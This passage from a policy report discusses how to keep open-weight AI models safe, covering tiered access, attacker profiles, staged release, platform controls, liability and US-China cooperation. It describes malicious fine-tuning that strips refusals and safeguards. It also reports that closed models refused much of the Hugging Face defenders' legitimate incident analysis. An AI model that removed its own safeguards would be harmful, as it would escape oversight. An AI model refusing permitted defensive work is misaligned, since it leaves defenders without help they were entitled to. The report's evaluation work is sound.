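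Verified researchers could bring specialist knowledge that the developer lacks, so they could catch some abilities that general testers would miss. Someone would have to pay for the identity checks, monitoring and servers, and Özcan and colleagues think developers who believe in openness should be prepared to invest in them. However, a single approved user could leak the weights. A sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights out of researchers' reach, but researchers then can't merge or edit them freely, so they would find less.

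Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous to release in any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where they work, also suggests limiting some weights to verified users.

Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. In their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), a regulator or independent evaluator assigns each system to one of three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models are deliberately limited and can have open weights. Tier 2 is for research and business, with more identity checks as models become more capable. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations can use and nobody can download freely. The evaluator rates the system on four scales and takes the highest result:

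tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

A model with Tier 2 capability would move toward Tier 3 if it could work autonomously for long periods with authority to act in other systems. The developer couldn't lower the tier by calling the model an educational product. Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost certainly be in Tier 3, because it matched the best closed models of four or five months earlier.

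Autonomy is hard to rate for an open-weight model because it depends partly on software that others add later. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who says safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". A regulator could assume that someone will build the most autonomous system possible, but then many models that now seem suitable for Tier 2 would move to Tier 3.

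The safety scale would also be strict, because it covers whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. Including this would encourage developers to run a test that most of them skip. But few current safeguards would pass, so a regulator that applied the rule literally would restrict many models that people already use.

Toh and Jain want an international body to publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. However, a developer that ignores the access tiers still has a working model, whereas a company that ignores internet standards has equipment that can't communicate with everyone else's. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights will leak and that some developers will publish anyway, but argue that tiers would still make uncontrolled frontier models rarer.

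### Agreeing on which attackers to consider

All these proposals depend on assumptions about the attacker. Zhang wants developers to write down those assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see the results. He divides each of his six attacker attributes into four or five levels, so that developers can be fairly precise.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but hardly any money. This person already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, with participants who have doctoral-level knowledge. His other example is a group of five criminals with rented servers, moderate funds and little knowledge of their target. A better test for this group is whether the model speeds up research on the target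 over several sessions. An evaluator who called both attackers "moderately capable" might use the same test for both and miss what makes each one dangerous.

Zhang also considers what attackers have spent in the past. In an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. He estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning, of the kind OpenAI did with gpt-oss, costs between $1 million and $10 million. But the people who alter a model may not be the people who misuse it, so a developer should specify an attacker for each role.

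Writing these assumptions down takes little work compared with running the tests. It wouldn't reveal new abilities on its own, but it would show readers what a developer had left out, such as attackers with private data or more than a month to work. Developers could still choose conveniently weak attackers, but publishing the attacker profile in advance would make that easier to notice, particularly if an institute used the same profile for several models.

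Past attacks are also an uncertain guide. Zhang has little data on very expensive operations. His figures on timing combine the time terrorists spend planning attacks with the time hackers spend inside a network before someone detects them, and AI may shorten both.

### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, set out its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argues that a developer should ask whether the model is safe and whether the rest of the world is ready for it. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports.

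The company tested its own models more thoroughly than most developers do. It ran harmful prompts in 17 languages, with text, images and audio, alongside similar harmless ones. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that these versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already gave.

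Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning its models to comply with requests, which would reveal abilities hidden behind refusals. Unlike OpenAI, it does not describe teaching them biology or hacking, so its result is weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could add. Its comparison with existing models also does not account for the baseline rising as more capable models are released. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

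Its stages would let outsiders look for several kinds of missed ability while the developer can still stop:

| Stage | What outsiders could find | Can the developer still withdraw? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected defenders send prompts and connect tools | Abilities that need better prompts or software | Yes |
| Selected defenders fine-tune a hosted copy | Abilities that need some training or specialist data | Yes |
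| Selected researchers study the weights | Abilities that need direct editing or merging | Yes, if nobody leaks a copy |
| The public uses a monitored service | Unexpected uses and patterns of misuse | Yes |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Anything the downloader can bring out, whether or not they report it | No |

(Thinking Machines doesn't treat these as a fixed sequence, and a model can stop at any stage.)

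Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful addition. A vaccine laboratory could train the model on its own data and report a worrying result before anyone can download the weights. But the laboratory might be reluctant to upload valuable data to another company, and an attacker wouldn't volunteer. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

The delay can be fairly short. CAISI took 20 days to publish its findings on GLM-5.3 after it could download the weights. If Z.ai had given CAISI the weights when it announced the model on August 14, and the work had taken as long, the results would have arrived on September 3. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, so waiting another week would have been enough to have the results before release. A full study with malicious fine-tuning would take longer.

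During a staged release, developers pay to host the model and risk losing users to a rival that publishes immediately. Every extra stage also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, although the developer can watch for this and revoke access. The bigger problem is that Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or how it would measure whether society is ready. Without such criteria, staged release could simply delay a decision the developer has already made.

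### Duties after release

Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as the natural place to control access once the weights are public. A platform could verify the identity of people who download certain models, monitor derivatives and share warnings with other platforms. Monitoring would catch some derivatives whose makers openly describe their changes. These controls would cost the platform money and inconvenience honest users, and people could move to a site with fewer rules. The controls would therefore work best if ModelScope and Hugging Face adopted similar ones.

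Platforms already scan model files automatically. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a tool from the security company Protect AI that has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models, partly through its integration with Hugging Face. But Guardian checks for threats to the person who runs the model, such as hidden backdoors, so a model that is very good at hacking can still pass the scan.

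Companies that run open-weight models for customers could also be required to check those customers' identities. This would work better for large models than for small ones, because few people have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Governments could extend the checks to companies that rent out processors. Suppose these companies had to report any customer who used more than 10,000 processor-hours for training. An attacker who spent $1 million at $4 per processor-hour would use 250,000 hours and be easy to notice. But the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of students and small companies. Monitoring what customers train would be more effective but much more intrusive.

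**Shared testing.** Institutes could divide the testing of the most popular derivatives among themselves. Suppose ten institutes can each test 100 models a year, one model in 100 is dangerous, and each test has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. If the institutes test 1,000 different models, they find five dangerous ones on average. If they instead test 500 models twice, with independent tests, they catch 75% of the dangerous ones in that smaller group, which is fewer than four on average. Dividing the work is better in this example, though a second test would make sense for the models with the most users.

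The Japanese institute estimates that running GLM-5.3 on one hacking benchmark costs $679, so a thousand such runs would cost about $680,000. Smaller models would cost less, but staff time and biology tests would add a lot. A group of governments could afford this, and the testing would catch abilities that ordinary developers add by accident. It would miss private derivatives and dangerous ones that few people download.

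**Incident reporting.** People sometimes discover dangerous abilities and don't tell anyone else. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also use signs of abuse on similar closed models to guess how people might be misusing open ones. Reporting takes fewer resources than testing, but a company may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, and a detailed public report could teach attackers. Software companies handle a similar problem by letting researchers report flaws privately and giving developers time to fix them. This works less well for open-weight models because the developer can't fix existing copies, though it can still warn people and test its next model.

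**Liability.** Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. One answer would be to make modifiers pay for harm that they could have prevented by testing. This could reach abilities that come from private data, since the modifier may be the only one who can test for them. But a modifier who cares only about money will pay for a test only if

cost of the test < p × q × L

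Here p is the chance that the modified model causes harm the test would have prevented, q is the chance that investigators trace the harm to the modifier, and L is the amount the modifier would have to pay. If a test costs $500, p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 5%, L has to be more than $100 million. Most hobbyists and start-ups couldn't pay that, so the threat of liability wouldn't give them much more reason to test.

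Liability would work better for large companies, which have more to lose and are easier to trace. It could also discourage reporting, because a company that reports a dangerous ability might be giving evidence against itself. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting modifiers who test their models and promptly report what they find.

### The case against new limits

American politicians have proposed much tighter limits than most of these researchers have. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme. Developers cannot do that to downloaded copies, so applying the bill to open-weight models would effectively ban publishing the most powerful ones. Also that month, the administration was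 reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models.

Many companies oppose such limits. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined them, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic didn't sign.

In its argument about competition and national influence, Brookings says people around the world will use the best models whatever their country of origin, so an American company can win users only by building something better. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home, reduced innovation and didn't stop Chinese cars from spreading elsewhere. Hall cites a Mozilla report that Chinese open-weight models made up seven of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service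 that gives developers access to many companies' models.

This is a strong argument against banning foreign models or stopping American companies from publishing. If American developers withdrew, many users would switch to Chinese models, and the US government would have less influence over how developers test them. The comparison with cars is much less relevant to a short period of testing before release, because a two-week test delays a model once, while a tariff keeps a product expensive for as long as it lasts. Repeated delays could still matter when new models appear every few weeks, so governments would have to keep them short and predictable.

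Nvidia is more concerned about the effect of restrictions on defenders. In July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which now has more than a hundred partners. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents after closed models had refused much of the work. The alliance warns that blanket restrictions would weaken such defenders and make everyone depend on a few closed providers.

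The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but not that they need every new model as soon as it is finished. GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it wasn't the best model available. Staged release could also give defenders a new model before attackers have it, although organisations that weren't selected would have to wait.

Nvidia benefits from having more open models because it sells the processors that people use to run them. But the alliance also supports strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rules against malicious use, and it wants governments and companies to pay for shared test data, attack simulators and red-teaming tools. Thinking Machines is a partner, even though it says that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward". Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone should be able to stop a release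 after a bad test result.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities. He is also uneasy about leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Toh and Jain accept that their tiers would concentrate capability. They would reduce this by keeping Tier 2 broad and letting vetted researchers use Tier 3 models, but the people who run the system would still decide who qualifies.

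Stoica is mostly right about rules that apply in only one country. Such rules can delay a capability if that country's developers are ahead, as American developers of closed models currently are, but only until someone else publishes a similar model. Whether a delay of a few months justifies the rules' drawbacks depends on how defenders use the time. A longer delay would require developers in several countries to follow similar rules.

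### Cooperation between countries

Özcan and colleagues want the international network of government institutes to agree on common standards. They also suggest that each institute work with its country's security agencies, which could help design tests using classified information about weapons and attackers. The institutes would then turn the findings into guidance they could share abroad.

This is one of the few proposals that could catch abilities that depend on secret data, at least when a government has that data. But outsiders couldn't check the results, and they might not believe a government that called a foreign company's model dangerous. The institutes also have different priorities. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues saw Britain's as focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's as more interested in particular applications.

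One proposal for outside scientific advice draws on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. A similar board for AI could review new fine-tuning methods and recommend when institutes should retest older models. This would help detect abilities that models gain after release, but only in models that someone thinks to retest.

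Tse and colleagues report that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its preliminary report of July 2026, called shared and standardised risk thresholds urgently needed. A shared threshold would prevent a developer in one country from calling a model safe based on a test result that another country's institute would call dangerous. But if countries applied the threshold only to the model as released, they would all miss the abilities that appear after fine-tuning, so they would also have to agree on how much fine-tuning to do before measuring.

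An agreement between the United States and China would matter most, because their companies make most of the leading models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, while China was promoting open-source AI to the rest of the world. At the White House that month, President Xi called for safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

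They still agreed to keep discussing the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The plan became more specific in November. Through the dialogue, the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

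Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

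Developers and institutes in both countries could avoid some testing mistakes by exchanging software settings beforehand, which would take very little effort. Japan's institute, for example, nearly reported that GLM-5.3 was bad at building exploits because its test software used the wrong settings. They could also compare how they fine-tune models to find the worst case, though each government may worry about teaching the other to attack. Developers and institutes could start by exchanging test software and settings, without sharing the most sensitive data.

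The alert channel would mainly help after release. Suppose CAISI found that someone had turned a Chinese model into a much better hacking tool. It could warn the Chinese government, which could tell companies what to patch and ask ModelScope to remove the file. Neither the alert channel nor shared methods would require developers to test altered versions of their models before publishing them.

The United States and China both have reasons to go further. A criminal can use a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one. The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from American and Chinese AI companies, describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. But it is much harder for governments to agree on when to stop a company from publishing a model than for researchers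 to agree on what to study.

### Strengthening defences before open models catch up

Governments can also assume that most capabilities will eventually become freely available, and prepare for them in the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

Stronger defences also protect against some models that nobody tests. Once a company has fixed a flaw, an attacker can't exploit it with any model, including a private one trained on secret data. Partly for this reason, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate part of the Singapore Consensus in 2026, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control.

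The main difficulty is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious vulnerabilities and told maintainers about roughly 530 of them. The maintainers had fixed 75, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

A rough calculation shows how far a few months might go at that rate. If maintainers fix r flaws a month, the share of N known flaws that they can fix during a lag of L months is

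r × L / N

Maintainers had fixed 75 flaws by May 22, or about 50 a month since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. At that rate, they would fix about 250 of the 1,587 flaws, or 16%, over a five-month lag. They would have to work more than six times as fast to fix them all. The rate probably rose later, since some fixes were already under way in May, but models also keep finding new flaws.

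Users then have to install the fixes. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that attackers take less than a day on average to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. The median time to fully fix flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43.

Aspen Digital therefore wants the government to put more effort into helping defenders than into restricting models. It proposes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publish a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with worked examples and training. It warns that giving people the models without help in checking the results would mostly produce false alarms. In July 2026 the government announced a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but Aspen Digital says it is unclear how the clearinghouse will help organisations that can't afford to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

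Some of the same tools would help attackers. But defenders have legitimate access to their own systems, so they can test them for weaknesses openly and repeatedly. They also have more people and computing power in total, though a rural water company may have neither. Helping organisations like that would probably reduce the risk from open-weight models more than giving a large bank another tool.

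Governments can make it harder to turn information into a biological weapon, even though patching doesn't work for biology. Bengio and colleagues recommend that suppliers worldwide screen orders for synthetic DNA, so they can notice someone trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. Screening works regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any. It has to be global because a determined buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

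In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations suggests that agencies responsible for such threats tell the AI institutes which dangers to test for, and that the institutes tell the agencies what new models can do. A warning about a closed model's capabilities could then reach DNA suppliers or software maintainers months before an open-weight model had the same capabilities.
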